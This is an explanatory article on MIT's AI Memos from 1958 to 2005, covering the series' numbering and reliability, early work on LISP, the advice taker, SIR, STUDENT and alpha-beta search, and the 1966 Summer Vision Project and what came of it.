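# The MIT AI Memos: the working papers of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory

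## What are the MIT AI Memos, and how did the series work?

The MIT AI Memos are numbered working papers that artificial intelligence researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote, mostly for one another, between 1958 and 2005. Some explain how to load a tape or add a teletype to a computer. Others introduced ideas that the whole field adopted, including the programming language LISP. MIT Libraries' online archive holds 1,217 of them.

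### The laboratory and its names

John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started the group soon after both became assistant professors in MIT's mathematics department. In *Introduction to the COMTEX Microfiche Edition*, a 1983 preface to a reissue of the early memos, Minsky recalled that both men were obsessed with how a mind does "common sense reasoning" but approached the question differently. McCarthy wanted logical and mathematical foundations for reasoning, and cared about programming languages and the design of computers. Minsky worked on heuristics (rules that often shorten the search for a solution but cannot guarantee one), on reasoning by analogy and pattern recognition, and on how brains might work.

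*A Marriage of Convenience* (Chiou, Music and colleagues, 2001), a history by four MIT students, dates the founding to 1959. It also repeats a story from Joel Moses, who wrote several of the early memos. McCarthy and Minsky ran into the director of MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics (RLE) in a corridor, asked for $50,000 to start a group, and got it. Moses thought this happened in about 1958, and the paper record supports him. The catalogue of early LISP documents on the Software Preservation Group's *MIT* page lists Memo 5 with the date 20 November 1958 and the heading "Artificial Intelligence Project, RLE and MIT Computation Center".

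In 1963 the group joined Project MAC, a new programme meant to gather MIT's computer researchers into one community. The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) funded the project with a first contract of $2.2 million, and about a third of the project's budget went to artificial intelligence. Minsky remembered a ten-year "golden age" in which the group followed whatever scientific direction it thought best. The group left Project MAC in 1970 to become the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Chiou and colleagues traced the split to old differences of culture and mission and newer ones over space, funding and computers, rather than to a single quarrel. The rest of Project MAC became the Laboratory for Computer Science. The two laboratories merged into the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) on 1 July 2003, forty years to the day after Project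 MAC began, according to MIT CSAIL's *LCS and AI Labs Merge*.

McCarthy had left for Stanford long before, though the sources disagree about when. Minsky wrote "around 1964", while the student historians and a note on Stanford's reprint of McCarthy (1960) give 1962. The memos support 1962. In MIT CSAIL's *Artificial Intelligence Laboratory Series Complete Listing*, McCarthy's name appears on AIM-31, of January 1962, and on the undated AIM-32 and AIM-34, but not again up to AIM-99. Seymour Papert, a mathematician who had spent five years studying child development with Jean Piaget in Geneva, arrived soon afterwards and ran the laboratory jointly with Minsky for a decade. Papert's first memo, written with Minsky, is AIM-73 of November 1964. Perhaps Minsky, who warned readers that his memory was "as treacherous as anyone's", confused the date of McCarthy's departure with that of Papert's arrival.

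MIT Libraries dates the collection 1959–2004, but both ends are off by a year. McCarthy's Memo 1 dates from September 1958, while CSAIL's listing runs to AIM-2005-037 and its latest date is 19 December 2005. The Libraries may have chosen 1959 because the earliest-dated memo in that listing, AIM-8, is from 13 March 1959.

### Reading the numbers

For decades the laboratory numbered the memos in a single sequence starting at 1. By 2005 it had switched to numbers that begin with the year.

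A letter after the number usually means a revision. AIM-240, the manual for a program that simulates a PDP-11 computer, came out in December 1971, and AIM-240A followed two months later. The archive keeps a separate record for each. But some lettered memos are new papers. AIM-97A is a sequel to AIM-97, and AIM-89A and AIM-89B, on computer experiments in finite algebra, are by the same author as AIM-89 but are different papers.

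Revisions also kept the original memo's number, which is a bigger problem for anyone trying to date an idea. The MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Bibliography* (1976), itself AIM-191, lists Memo 30 as "The Tree Prune (TP) Algorithm", by Tim Hart and Daniel Edwards, from December 1961, and gives the title of the October 1963 revision as "The alpha-beta Heuristic". Alpha-beta is a method for skipping branches of a game tree that cannot affect the choice of move. CSAIL's listing gives the 1963 title with the 1961 date and misnames Edwards as "D.J. Richards".

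From number 219 onward, the memos shared their numbering with the AI Technical Reports, the companion series for finished work, mostly theses, so a gap in the memo numbers doesn't necessarily mean a memo is lost. Numbers 219 to 236 all belong to reports, the oldest from June 1964, while memos 218 and 237 date from August and September 1971. The laboratory seems to have set aside this block of numbers in 1971 for its earlier theses.

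Other numbers belong to papers that nobody wrote. The 1976 bibliography marks seven entries "never written", including Papert's "Paradoxical Perception" (AIM-124) and a paper by Minsky and Papert on learning and teaching (AIM-193), so the laboratory evidently assigned numbers before papers were written. The bibliography also lists AIM-42, Minsky's "Proposed Research on Learning", without marking it "never written", but CSAIL's listing skips from 41 to 43.

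Many memos also had a number in a second series. Project MAC numbered its own memoranda, so AIM-97 is also MAC-M-310. Papert's LOGO group, which taught children to program, had a series too, and AIM-246 is also LOGO Memo 1. These second numbers matter because authors used them. AIM-89B, for example, refers to its predecessor, AIM-89A, only as MAC-M-245.

### What a memo was for

Minsky described the memos as "little more than half-baked schemes, written down for others" to use, inside or outside the laboratory. The early memos fit that description. McCarthy warned that Memo 1, *An Algebraic Language for the Manipulation of Symbolic Expressions*, was "only an outline" and sketchy on some important points. AIM-50 asks for suggestions on LISP conventions "in a hurry". In AIM-120, a proposal for vision software, Minsky wanted immediate comments because he thought work should start at once.

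The memos ranked above working papers and below technical reports and journal articles. Working papers were for colleagues only, and included program listings, circuit diagrams and even charts of the machinery under the laboratory floor. A paper could move up in rank. A 1973 memo on a program that turned camera images into line drawings had begun two years earlier as "Vision Flash 16", in an internal series. McCarthy (1959) wrote on the memo *Recursive Functions of Symbolic Expressions and Their Computation by Machine* that a revised version would go to a journal, and a journal published it in April 1960.

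According to Minsky, some large projects hardly appear in the memos. The work on perceptrons, an early type of learning machine, came out "only in book form", and LOGO research had its own series. The laboratory's bibliography at least partly contradicts both statements. It lists AIM-140, "Perceptrons and Pattern Recognition", and AIM-167, "Linear Separation and Learning", as memos that later went into the book, and it gives AI Memo numbers to about twenty LOGO papers. Minsky did say he had written the preface hastily and did not want anyone to regard it as history.

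The preface is more useful as a record of what the group never wrote up, since no catalogue can supply that. The group built eyeglasses with tiny screens that projected solid images before the eyes, and a small wireless terminal that was soon stolen, but left no memo on either. Nobody documented the computer graphics, which people regarded as mere "hacks" for amazing visitors. Minsky thought the greatest loss was of ideas that everyone in the building already understood, because nobody writes up what they can explain in a few moments. AIM-306, the 1974 memo on "frames" (remembered frameworks that a mind adapts to each new situation), was almost never written for this reason. Colleagues told Minsky the idea was obvious, and he wrote it down only after meeting someone who disliked it. If a subject is missing from the memos, that is therefore weak evidence that the laboratory ignored it.

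Some memos have since disappeared. Minsky could not find any copies of several and asked readers for them. He had to leave out others because he lacked permission to reprint them. The remaining memos filled 455 microfiche covering 1958 to 1979, according to the University at Albany Libraries' record of the edition, *Artificial Intelligence Memoranda of the AI Laboratory*.

### The claim that everything was new

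Minsky wrote that the group's early strategy was "to be unscholarly". They assumed that whatever they did was so likely to be new that nobody needed to review the literature or double-check anything. He wrote that this assumption "almost always turned out true".

This description exaggerates the group's habits. Before writing AIM-38, Bertram Raphael attended Noam Chomsky's and Victor Yngve's courses and read the published work on semantics, information retrieval and mechanical translation. In AIM-40, Donald Dawson responded to papers by Davis, Putnam and Wang on automatic proof. In AIM-33, Minsky presented a universal Turing machine (a simple abstract computer that can carry out any computation) as "the smallest yet reported", which suggests he had looked at what others had reported. The researchers were not always so confident of their results either. Michael Levin warned readers of AIM-92,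 on model theory, that it might contain serious errors, and McCarthy admitted in AIM-15 that one of his proof methods had turned out to have "certain bugs".

It is harder to tell whether the work was in fact new. Minsky was badly placed to judge, because his group did not look for precedents and so was unlikely to find any. The claim of novelty is most plausible for programming, where there was little earlier literature. AIM-39, for example, describes a LISP compiler as the first to compile itself while running under an interpreter. Even in programming, though, others were working on similar ideas. Minsky credited McCarthy with inventing time-sharing, which lets several people use one computer at once. Chiou and colleagues credit McCarthy with the first idea but note several influences and parallel developments, including two MIT projects that Fernando Corbató and Jack Dennis led from 1960.

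Minsky's own memo is evidence against the preface for subjects that an older discipline had already studied. In AIM-267, a 1972 paper on mechanical arms, he was sure that people in prosthetics, orthopaedics and mechanical engineering had already discussed many of the same matters, and he asked readers to send references. Readers can reasonably expect real firsts among the memos on interactive programming, but if a memo on mathematics or machinery mentions no earlier work, such work may still exist.

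### Twenty memos from 1965 and 1966

Most of the series is less famous than AIM-306 or AIM-100, the 1966 plan for a summer project on computer vision. The twenty memos from AIM-80 to AIM-99 give some idea of the laboratory's ordinary business. CSAIL's listing dates them from June 1965 to October 1968, but the two latest dates mislead. AIM-90 appears there under the date of a revision, three years after the original, and the July 1967 date on AIM-87 seems to belong to a later report on the same program. The twenty are really about one year's output. Sorted by their abstracts, they fall out like this:

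| Kind | Count | Memos |
|---|---|---|
| System manuals, tools and programming languages | 13 | 80–85, 87, 88, 90, 93, 95, 98, 99 |
| Mathematics | 3 | 89, 91, 92 |
| AI programs | 3 | 94, 96, 97 |
| Proposals | 1 | 86 |

The AI programs are a checkers program that learns, a program that recognises brick-shaped solids and a program that does symbolic integration. The only proposal is Minsky's design for a robot hand, though he doubted it would resemble anything the group built. Nearly all the other memos describe tools that make a computer usable, such as a text editor, a file layout for magnetic tape, routines for finding errors in LISP programs and two new versions of LISP. AIM-87, 95 and 99, which describe languages for matching and transforming patterns, could be counted as AI research instead, but tools would still make up half the total.

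In the 1950s a programmer at MIT handed over a deck of punched cards and waited hours or days for the result. Jerome Saltzer, whom the student historians interviewed, said that AI programming needed "a dozen interactions an hour rather than one a day". By 1964 the group had its own computer, a PDP-6 that Minsky had bought. Its members wrote much of the basic software themselves, and the memos served as the manuals. AIM-118 lists a series of ways to restart the machine, ending with a paper tape and the instructions on the inside of a cabinet door.

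The proportion varies across the series. AIM-40 to AIM-49, from 1963 and shortly before, are proposals, theory and AI programs, with no manuals among them. Memos about tools became more common once the group had its own machine to maintain. The seven memos from AIM-103 to AIM-109 are all about the PDP-6, its software or the devices attached to it.

### Finding and citing a memo

A memo's record in MIT's own archive is the best thing to cite. The record for AIM-8 is typical and includes the author, title, abstract, exact date, identifier (AIM-008) and a file to download. Visitors can browse the archive by title, but CSAIL's listing is more convenient for browsing by number. It runs from the newest memo to the oldest, ending at AIM-6, and includes abstracts for most of them.

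The Software Preservation Group's catalogue includes Memos 1 to 5, but only the first page of Memo 2. Some of its copies come from private owners. The scan of Memo 1 shows the name and home address of Roland Silver, who wrote several later memos. MIT Libraries has a larger collection of 1,835 items, which includes laboratory papers outside the memo series, such as a 1971 note on how a program might interpret shadows and cracks in a picture.

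A citation should give the author, the title, the memo number including any letter, and the date. It also helps to name the issuing body at the time, which was the Artificial Intelligence Project for Memo 5 and Project MAC for AIM-190 (March 1970). Dates and names in CSAIL's listing are worth checking against the 1976 bibliography, which also notes where a later memo or report replaced an earlier one. Titles need checking too, since CSAIL's entry for AIM-116A has "LISP 1.5" where the Software Preservation Group has "LISP 1.6".

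## What did the early memos propose, and what was built?

McCarthy wanted a machine that people could instruct by telling it facts, and most of the earliest memos describe the programming language he needed for it. Of the two, only the language was built. The group also proposed narrower programs that would do algebra problems or calculus, and several of these were working within a few years.

### LISP

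FORTRAN, the main scientific programming language of the time, was designed for numbers, but McCarthy wanted to compute with symbols, such as sentences of logic and algebraic formulas. In AIM-8, dated 4 March 1959 in its text and 13 March in the archive, he reduced this kind of computing to a small mathematical system. Every piece of data is either a single symbol, such as X, or a list of symbols and other lists. The formula X(X+A) becomes the list (TIMES,X,(PLUS,X,A)).

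Three basic functions take lists apart and put them together. "First" gives the first item of a list, so first of (A,B,C) is A. "Rest" gives what remains, which is (B,C). "Combine" puts an item at the front of a list, so combining A with (B,C) restores the original. McCarthy added conditional expressions, which check conditions in order and give the result attached to the first true one. He also allowed recursion, in which a function appears inside its own definition. He showed that these few parts are enough to compute anything a Turing machine can.

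His main example was a function that differentiates formulas. It has three cases:

- The derivative of a single symbol is ONE if the symbol is the variable and ZERO if it is anything else.
- The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives of its terms.
- The derivative of a product is a sum of copies of the product, each with a different factor differentiated.

For X(X+A), the product rule gives two terms, (TIMES,ONE,(PLUS,X,A)) and (TIMES,X,(PLUS,ONE,ZERO)). Their sum is (X+A)+X, or 2X+A, but the function does not simplify its result. Because the function applies itself to each part of a formula, the same three cases cover formulas of any depth.

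LISP functions can be written as lists, so one LISP function can work on another. McCarthy used this to define "eval", a function that takes any LISP expression and computes its value. The definition contained two errors, one conceptual, and he issued a correction on 23 March. McCarthy (1978) recalled in *History of LISP* that he had devised the list notation for functions only for the paper, "with no thought" that people would write programs in it. Then Steve Russell, one of the group's programmers, noticed that eval could serve as an interpreter (a program that runs other programs directly) and coded it by hand. The interpreter froze into the language some choices that McCarthy had made lightheartedly and later regretted, including a notation that needs too many parentheses.

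*Artificial Intelligence*, a 1959 progress report by McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, describes twenty useful subroutines that the group had written in LISP, translated by hand into the IBM 704's machine language and tested. A simple differentiation program worked, but the compiler, which would automate the translation, was still a draft. The report calls the three list functions car, cdr and cons, the names that LISP programmers came to know. "Car" stands for "Contents of the Address part of Register", after the part of a 704 memory word that held the pointer to an item.

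### The advice taker

LISP was meant for experiments with a program that McCarthy called the advice taker. AIM-17, *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960), has the same title and summary as a talk he gave at Teddington, England, in December 1958. It observes that programmers give a computer a sequence of commands, while people mostly describe a situation to each other and add what they want done. The advantage of descriptions is that the listener can combine them with earlier knowledge and their order matters less. McCarthy thought a program had to be capable of being told something before it could learn it. He proposed to say that a program has common sense if it deduces for itself a wide enough range of immediate consequences from what it is told and what it already knows.

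His example was a trip to the airport. The program has these facts:

- I am at my desk, and the desk and my car are both at home.
- Home and the airport are both in the county.
- If one thing is at a second, and the second is at a third, the first is at the third.
- People can walk around at home and drive around in the county.
- Going to a place puts me there.
- I want to be at the airport.

It also has general rules for combining actions into plans. From all this it should reach the following conclusions, in roughly this order:

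1. If I am at my desk, I can walk to the car.
2. If I am at the car, I can drive from home to the airport.
3. Once I have walked to the car, I am at the car.
4. Once I have driven to the airport, I am at the airport.
5. Walking therefore gets me from the desk to the car.
6. Driving therefore gets me from the car to the airport.
7. Walking and then driving gets me from the desk to the airport.
8. Walk to the car.

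The last line is a command, which the program executes. Under McCarthy's rule for action, the program should carry out the first step of a plan if the plan leads from the present situation to a goal.

The deduction is easy once the program has these facts. The harder problem is finding them among everything else it has stored, since reasoning from all of it at once would take far too long. McCarthy proposed to file facts on property lists, under whatever they were about. The program would look up "I want to be at the airport", find nothing, and try the more general "I want to be at x" and then "I want x", collecting useful rules on the way. He worked through only the first few steps of this search, and hoped to formalise the heuristics in another paper before anyone started programming.

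The philosopher and logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who was in the audience, said in *Discussion of the Paper* that the talk belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He complained that the example left out time, although the right action depends on when the flight leaves and how fast the car goes, and that a taxi might be cheaper. His main objection was that a machine might hold "countless millions of facts", and he did not believe any program could pick out the ones relevant to an arbitrary problem. He thought this was orders of magnitude harder than finding good heuristics for simple logic. Oliver Selfridge, another researcher at the conference, replied that a technical objection did not make an idea half-baked, though he added that he was defending McCarthy and not the program.

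McCarthy answered that the trip was a way to think about kinds of reasoning and that he had never offered it as a practical problem. He agreed that practical problems would need a more complex model, but he thought the small one already contained the conceptual difficulties and that adding complexity would be easy once they were solved. He also said it would be cheating to give the program the fact that one can drive from home to the airport, because nobody remembers a separate fact for every pair of places in a county.

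This explains what the machine's memory should contain, but not how the machine would choose from it, so Bar-Hillel's main objection went largely unanswered. The advice taker also made little visible progress. McCarthy and his colleagues listed it in 1959 among projects on which "work continues", but none of the abstracts in MIT CSAIL's listing up to AIM-97, from 1966, describes a working version. The paper mattered more as a research programme for other people. On his home page, McCarthy called it "probably the first paper on logical AI", by which he meant AI that uses logic to store what it knows.

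### Answering questions in English

Students in the group tried to make a computer answer questions in something like ordinary English. Anthony Phillips's program, in AIM-16, compared a question with each sentence of a short text. It reduced both to a subject, verb, object, place and time, and built its answer from the sentences that matched. It could not combine two sentences to infer a third.

In AIM-43, "Proposal for a General Learning Machine", Bertram Raphael proposed a system that could learn "certain facts about arbitrary subject matter with an arbitrary vocabulary". He wrote that most researchers believed some general learning machine was essential to solving artificial intelligence, and he expected his system to be a significant step towards one. By November 1963 he had a working program, which he described in AIM-59. The work became his doctoral thesis in 1964, and the laboratory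 later issued it as AITR-220.

*SIR* (Raphael, 1964) describes a program named Semantic Information Retriever. SIR began with no stored information about nouns like "boy" or "table". When a user typed a statement, SIR matched it against a set of sentence patterns and stored the relation it expressed on the property lists of the words involved. In one conversation, the user entered that every boy is a person, that a finger is part of a hand, and that there are two hands on each person. SIR could not yet work out how many fingers John had, because it had nothing stored to show whether a finger was part of John. The user added that John is a boy. SIR then prompted for the number of fingers per hand and, after receiving it, answered 10. It did this by linking John to boys, boys to people, people to hands and hands to fingers, and multiplying the numbers along the way.

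SIR failed several times in the same conversation. It rejected "Each person has two hands" as ambiguous, because "has" can mean owning something or having it as a part, and the user had to rephrase. It could not handle a question about how many automobiles John has, and it did not recognise the form of "Who is President of the United States?" It handled positions better. After the user said that the boy was just to the left of the table, SIR replied that a lamp could not be just to the left of the table too.

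Raphael had therefore achieved only part of what he proposed. Users could introduce new nouns freely, which came close to the arbitrary vocabulary. But instead of arbitrary subject matter, SIR could handle only class membership, parts and wholes, ownership and some spatial relations. Raphael acknowledged that a representation suited to certain relations is usually unsuited to others, and he ended by describing how to build a more general system with a single logical language. He also wrote that an "understanding" machine must find the relevant facts in a large store. SIR found facts by following links between words, which worked for a few kinds of relation and the number of facts in a conversation, far fewer than the millions in Bar-Hillel's objection.

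Daniel Bobrow made a more modest proposal in AIM-45, for a program that would read algebra problems in restricted English, turn them into equations and solve them. For instance, to use an invented example, it would turn "Twice a number plus three is eleven" into 2x + 3 = 11 and report that x is 4. In AIM-66, of March 1964, he described a program that did this kind of work, known as STUDENT. The full account is AITR-219. Algebra made the task much easier, because a program that only has to produce equations can ignore most of what a sentence might mean. Bobrow acknowledged this, writing that within its limited framework the program "solved or circumvented" many of the difficulties of understanding English. He also promised to point out which of his methods would need more general replacements before they were really useful.

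T. G. Evans's program for intelligence-test puzzles was similarly narrow. The puzzles asked which figure relates to C as B relates to A. The program described the figures, looked for a rule that turned A into B, and adjusted the rule until it fitted C and one of the answers. The program had solved a number of them by October 1962, when Evans wrote AIM-46.

### Searching the tree of moves

A chess program has to consider its own moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies and so on. The possibilities form a tree that quickly becomes too large to search. Hart and Edwards's alpha-beta method, from AIM-30, shortens the search.

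If White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, the program scores the nine resulting positions, with higher scores better for White. Black will choose the reply with the lowest score.

| White's move | Scores after Black's replies, in the order examined | What the move is worth to White |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 3, 8 | 3 |
| B | 2, then two replies skipped | 2 at most |
| C | 6, 4, 7 | 4 |

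Examining A shows that White can get at least 3. Black's first reply to B leads to a score of 2, so B is worth at most 2 and White will not play it. The other two replies can't change that, so the program skips them. It then examines C and chooses it, having scored seven positions instead of nine. In a deeper tree, skipping a reply would also skip all the moves that follow it.

The order in which the program examines moves affects how many positions it must score. If it had started with C, it would have found at once that White could get 4. It could then have dropped A after the score of 3 and B after the score of 2, and scored only six positions. The group had already seen the effect of order in an earlier chess program by Paul Abrahams, which looked for ways to force checkmate in two moves. The original version tried moves in nearly random order, and Abrahams changed it to begin with moves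 that had worked in similar lines of play. McCarthy and colleagues reported that the latest version had solved every problem they tried within four minutes, while people often took several hours.

Alpha-beta always finds a move as good as the one a full search to the same depth would find, even though Hart and Edwards called it a heuristic. The risk of error in a chess program comes from how it scores positions and where it stops searching. Alan Kotok's program, described in AIM-41, used alpha-beta and stopped at either a maximum depth or a stable position. Kotok wrote that it had played "four long game fragments" at the level of an amateur with about 100 games of experience. The evidence for even this modest claim is thin, because it consists of partial games and Kotok's own comparison.

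### Integration

Differentiation follows fixed rules, so it made an easy first example for LISP. Integration, the reverse process, has no such simple procedure, so calculus students learn a collection of tricks and try them until one works. James Slagle began writing an integration program, SAINT, in 1959. It used heuristics to choose among methods, much as a student would.

Joel Moses took another route in AIM-97 (June 1966). His program was purely algorithmic, meaning it followed definite procedures instead of trying likely ones. According to the abstract in MIT CSAIL's listing, it could integrate all but two of the problems SAINT had solved, and it ran 100 to 1,000 times faster. Some of the speedup may have come from faster computers. In the sequel, AIM-97A, Moses reported that the program could now solve all of SAINT's problems.

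The sequel also contained a decision procedure, which could identify certain formulas as having no integral in closed form, meaning one that can be written with the standard functions. When a heuristic program fails, its user can't tell whether the problem is impossible or the program missed the right method. The decision procedure removed that doubt for the formulas it covered.

Moses had not given up heuristics altogether. AIM-97 also presents the "Edge heuristic", which he expected to solve many more problems with the help of a few algorithms. He developed the work into a 268-page thesis, which the Software Preservation Group lists under December 1967. But SAINT had been surpassed quickly, and this was a warning to anyone who expected machine intelligence to come from better trial and error, because much of the calculus that had seemed to need a student's judgement turned out to need better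 mathematics.

### Proving theorems

In September 1963 Timothy Hart proposed a program to prove theorems in geometry. He wrote in AIM-56 that formal proofs were so long and tedious that mathematicians had done very little real mathematics with them, and that computers might take over the drudgery. Abrahams had been working since at least January 1961 on a "Proofchecker", which was meant to fill in the missing steps of textbook proofs. As of AIM-21, he had not yet programmed the heuristic part. Hart was more interested in machines that would find theorems and prove them on their own. He wrote that nobody had tried to make machines find theorems, but he believed "we are on the verge" of machines that could prove non-trivial theorems.

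In AIM-40, Donald Dawson had already given reasons for doubt. The logicians Martin Davis and Hilary Putnam had devised a general proof procedure, which they hoped to apply to elementary number theory. Roughly, the procedure assumes that a theorem is false and generates particular cases of the axioms until they contradict that assumption. Hao Wang objected that it was far too inefficient to prove anything non-trivial in that field, and he discussed improvements. Dawson argued that even the kind of improvements Wang had in mind would not be enough.

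Hart and Dawson could both be right, because Dawson's argument concerned one general procedure for number theory, while Hart planned a program designed for geometry. No later abstract up to AIM-97 reports a result from Hart's program. The best evidence for his optimism is that Lewis Norton's program ADEPT (AITR-222) proved almost 100 theorems of group theory. Group theory is the algebra of operations, such as rotations, that can be combined and undone. Whether ADEPT met Hart's prediction depends on what counts as non-trivial, which his abstract does not define.

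### Learning and neural nets

Both founders doubted that learning by small adjustments would lead to intelligence. In his Teddington talk, McCarthy discussed Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which learned by changing the weight it gave to features of a position. He thought that no existing or proposed program could discover a principle as abstract as "the opposition", a strategic idea in checkers. He also rejected having a machine try out arbitrary behaviours, for example by varying a network of artificial nerve cells. He argued that interesting behaviours were extremely rare among possible ones, and that a small, useful change in behaviour would have no simple counterpart in the network. More than seven years after the talk, Arnold Griffith was still refining Samuel's way of scoring positions in AIM-94.

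Minsky made a related argument about memory in AIM-48 (March 1963). In the neural-net models of the time, a connection between two cells changed according to the activity on either side of it. Minsky pointed out that this idea came from introspection and from the image of a path that deepens as people walk on it, not from observing real nerve cells. He considered it "useful and suggestive, but not sufficient". Such models could explain how an animal learns to connect a stimulus with a response, but did not seem to explain "higher, symbolic behavior". He concluded that physiologists should resume looking for specific places in the brain where memories are stored, an idea that had been unpopular for years.

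This has held up poorly as a prediction about which methods would work. Today's large language models are neural networks, and they handle English, algebra and proofs, all of which the group expected to need explicit symbols and rules. Minsky's narrower claim is harder to fault, since these models do not learn by the simple rule he criticised. Their training adjusts each connection according to its effect on the whole network's error.

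## What did the Summer Vision Project plan in 1966, and what came of it?

AIM-100 is a plan for eleven people to build part of a vision system in the summer of 1966. They planned to start in July with balls, bricks and cylinders on a plain background, then move on in August to objects such as tools and cups. They wrote several of the pieces that year, but no abstract from 1966 describes a program that could name the objects in front of a camera. By 1968 the laboratory had a system that recognised toy blocks, but recognising cups and tools took far longer.

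### A robot that needed eyes

The group wanted a machine that could find parts on a table, pick them up and assemble them. Minsky wrote in Project MAC's progress report for the year to July 1966 that the group so far had a hydraulic industrial arm with a simple gripper, an ordinary television camera, and the vidisector, an electronic camera that let a computer read the brightness of chosen points in a scene.

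The arm could already intercept a thrown ball and pick up a cube, but neither task required much visual analysis. The ball stood out so clearly from its surroundings that the computer did not have to analyse its shape. In the next demonstration, the arm would build a specified structure from objects piled on a table. Minsky expected this to be the first demonstration to need "a truly complex visual system".

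Minsky thought the problem was difficult "in an engineering sense rather than a theoretical one". He expected the analysis of real three-dimensional scenes to take up most of the group's attention "for an indefinite period". But he also wrote that a "first-generation system for seeing" should be working that fall.

### The plan

Papert (1966), in *The Summer Vision Project*, set three goals:

- **Figure-ground analysis:** divide a vidisector picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos".
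- **Region description:** work out the shape and surface properties of each region. Papert considered this inseparable in practice from the first goal.
- **Object identification:** name the objects by matching them with a vocabulary of known ones.

In July the objects would not overlap, each face would have its own uniform colour or texture, and the background would be plain. The first priority for August was similar objects with complicated surfaces and backgrounds, such as a cigarette pack with writing and coloured bands, or a cylindrical battery. Tools and cups would follow.

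Papert divided the work into ten parts. The table combines two that went to the same people.

| Job | People |
|---|---|
| Measure colour, texture and other surface properties | Speciner, with Gosper |
| Choose the measurements that suit a particular scene | Simpson |
| Propose regions with constant surface properties | Sussman |
| Keep track of the regions found so far | Lamport |
| Store a property list for each region | Sussman and Lamport |
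| Trace the boundary of each region | Sussman, consulting Greenblatt and Gosper |
| Describe the boundary curves and divide them into segments | White, Geffner and Simpson |
| Analyse shading, highlights and changes in texture | Benjamin and Speciner |
| Identify objects and direct the whole system | Henneman, Guzman and Sussman |

Papert's memo is dated 7 July 1966, but MIT's archive lists it under 1 July. The archive also dates White (1966), *Additions to Vision Library*, to 1 August and AIM-111 to 1 October. The cataloguers probably entered the first of the month when they had only the month.

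### How the system would recognise a cylinder

Papert used a cylinder to show what the later stages would produce. To use invented colours, the cylinder could have a red side and a white top and stand on a black table.

1. **Measure the surfaces.** The vidisector reads each point through three colour filters, and programs calculate properties such as the ratios between the readings. Ratios help because the side of a cylinder curves away from the light. If a bright point on it reads 80, 20 and 20 and a shaded point reads 40, 10 and 10, the brightness has halved but the ratio is 4:1:1 at both.
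2. **Find the regions.** One program looks for connected areas where the chosen properties stay constant. Another keeps a record of the picture and calls the first repeatedly until it has accounted for the scene. This should give three regions: the side, the top and the table.
3. **Make a property list for each region.** The list includes the region's surface quality, its size, the length of its boundary, the points on that boundary, the rectangle that encloses it and the regions next to it.
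4. **Trace the boundary.** The system looks again at each rectangle in finer detail and puts the points of the outer boundary in order.
5. **Divide the boundary into curves.** The top has a single smooth, convex boundary. The side has four segments: a straight line, a convex curve, another straight line and a concave curve. The two lines are parallel, and so are the two curves.
6. **Match the description.** The system compares the property lists with stored patterns. The description in step 5 is itself the pattern for a cylinder, so the object matches.

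The last step uses rules that each pair a pattern with an action. If a region's property list fits the pattern, the action can change the list or call any other function in the system. Papert chose this form to make it easy to add heuristic rules later.

Papert considered starting from surfaces instead of lines an original feature of the design. The approach depends heavily on the July rule that each face has a distinct colour or texture, because otherwise step 2 may merge two faces into one region. He was not quite consistent about this rule, since his list of July objects includes bricks with faces "of the same or different colors".

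### What the group wrote in 1966

By the end of July, Sussman and Guzman had issued AIM-102, "A Quick Look at Some of Our Programs". AIM-110, which John White wrote in September, best matches the plan. According to its abstract in MIT CSAIL's listing, several programs could turn the vidisector's output into mathematical descriptions of the boundaries around objects. They fitted each stretch of boundary points with a straight line or a conic, which is a curve such as a circle or an ellipse. So the group had at least a version of steps 4 and 5 within about two months.

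*Summer Vision Programs* (Lamport, 1966) documented more of the work in 25 pages, starting from a square array of numbers that describes a scene. Leslie Lamport, who went on to become famous for his work on distributed computing, later wrote that he did not remember the document but thought it described the LISP programs he wrote that summer. He judged it to be "of no technical interest" except as evidence that he was already writing precise documentation.

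Other programs followed the plan less closely. SIDES 21, by Richard Greenblatt and Donald Sordillo (AIM-101, August), searched brightness values directly for the lines that form the sides of a solid, the approach Papert's design avoided. Larry Krakauer's CNTOUR (AIM-113, November) drew a relief map of the brightness in an image, useful for aiming and focusing the camera. The abstract of AIM-103 covers only additions to LAP, a tool for putting machine-language routines into LISP.

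These programs cover the beginning and middle of the process, but none of the abstracts reports the final stage, in which the system would name an object the camera had seen. In February 1967 Minsky was still proposing basic conventions for picture data in AIM-120, such as what value a program should get if it reads a point outside the picture. The group did keep the property lists. AIM-134, from June 1967, describes a function that records each region's outer boundary, holes, neighbours and shape, much as Papert had planned, so the group was still standardising the output of step 3 almost a year later.

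### Guzman's programs

Adolfo Guzman worked separately on the sixth and last step. *A Primitive Recognizer of Figures in a Scene* (AIM-119, January 1967) describes his program, which compared a scene with models of objects and picked out the objects that matched, including curved ones, whatever their position, orientation or size. A user had to enter the scene as a well-organised symbolic description without noise, so the program in effect assumed that the first five steps had worked perfectly. It also recognised only objects that nothing else obstructed.

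His next program, SEE, grouped the regions of a line drawing into separate bodies, without any models of the objects it might find. The clues came mostly from the corners. Where three regions meet in a Y, as at the near corner of a brick, they are probably faces of one object. Where lines meet in a T, the crossbar is often the edge of something in front, and the stem disappears behind it.

Guzman first described this work in AIM-139 (September 1967). In *Decomposition of a Visual Scene into Three-Dimensional Bodies* (AIM-171, January 1969), he reported that the program correctly handled bodies that partly hid one another, though the scenes still had to consist of straight lines, with no shadows or noise. His doctoral thesis, *Computer Recognition of Three-Dimensional Objects in a Visual Scene*, added ways to find the background and to cope with some inaccuracies in the drawing. Guzman concluded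 that a program could separate a scene into objects from their "pure form" alone. In AIM-204 (1970), Martin Rattner presented an extended version of the program that corrected many of its mistakes.

SEE therefore achieved a version of Papert's first goal for drawings of flat-faced objects. It did not name the objects, and it did not handle the balls and cylinders from the July list.

### Cameras and blocks

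The laboratory made progress with real images by restricting itself to a "blocks world", a test scene of simple solids such as bricks and wedges. MIT Technology Review's *The Tricky Challenge of Making Machines That See* (1968), a reprint of an article by Minsky, describes a computer with a camera and an arm that could recognise blocks of various sizes and shapes, and could sort them by size or stack them as high as possible without step-by-step instructions.

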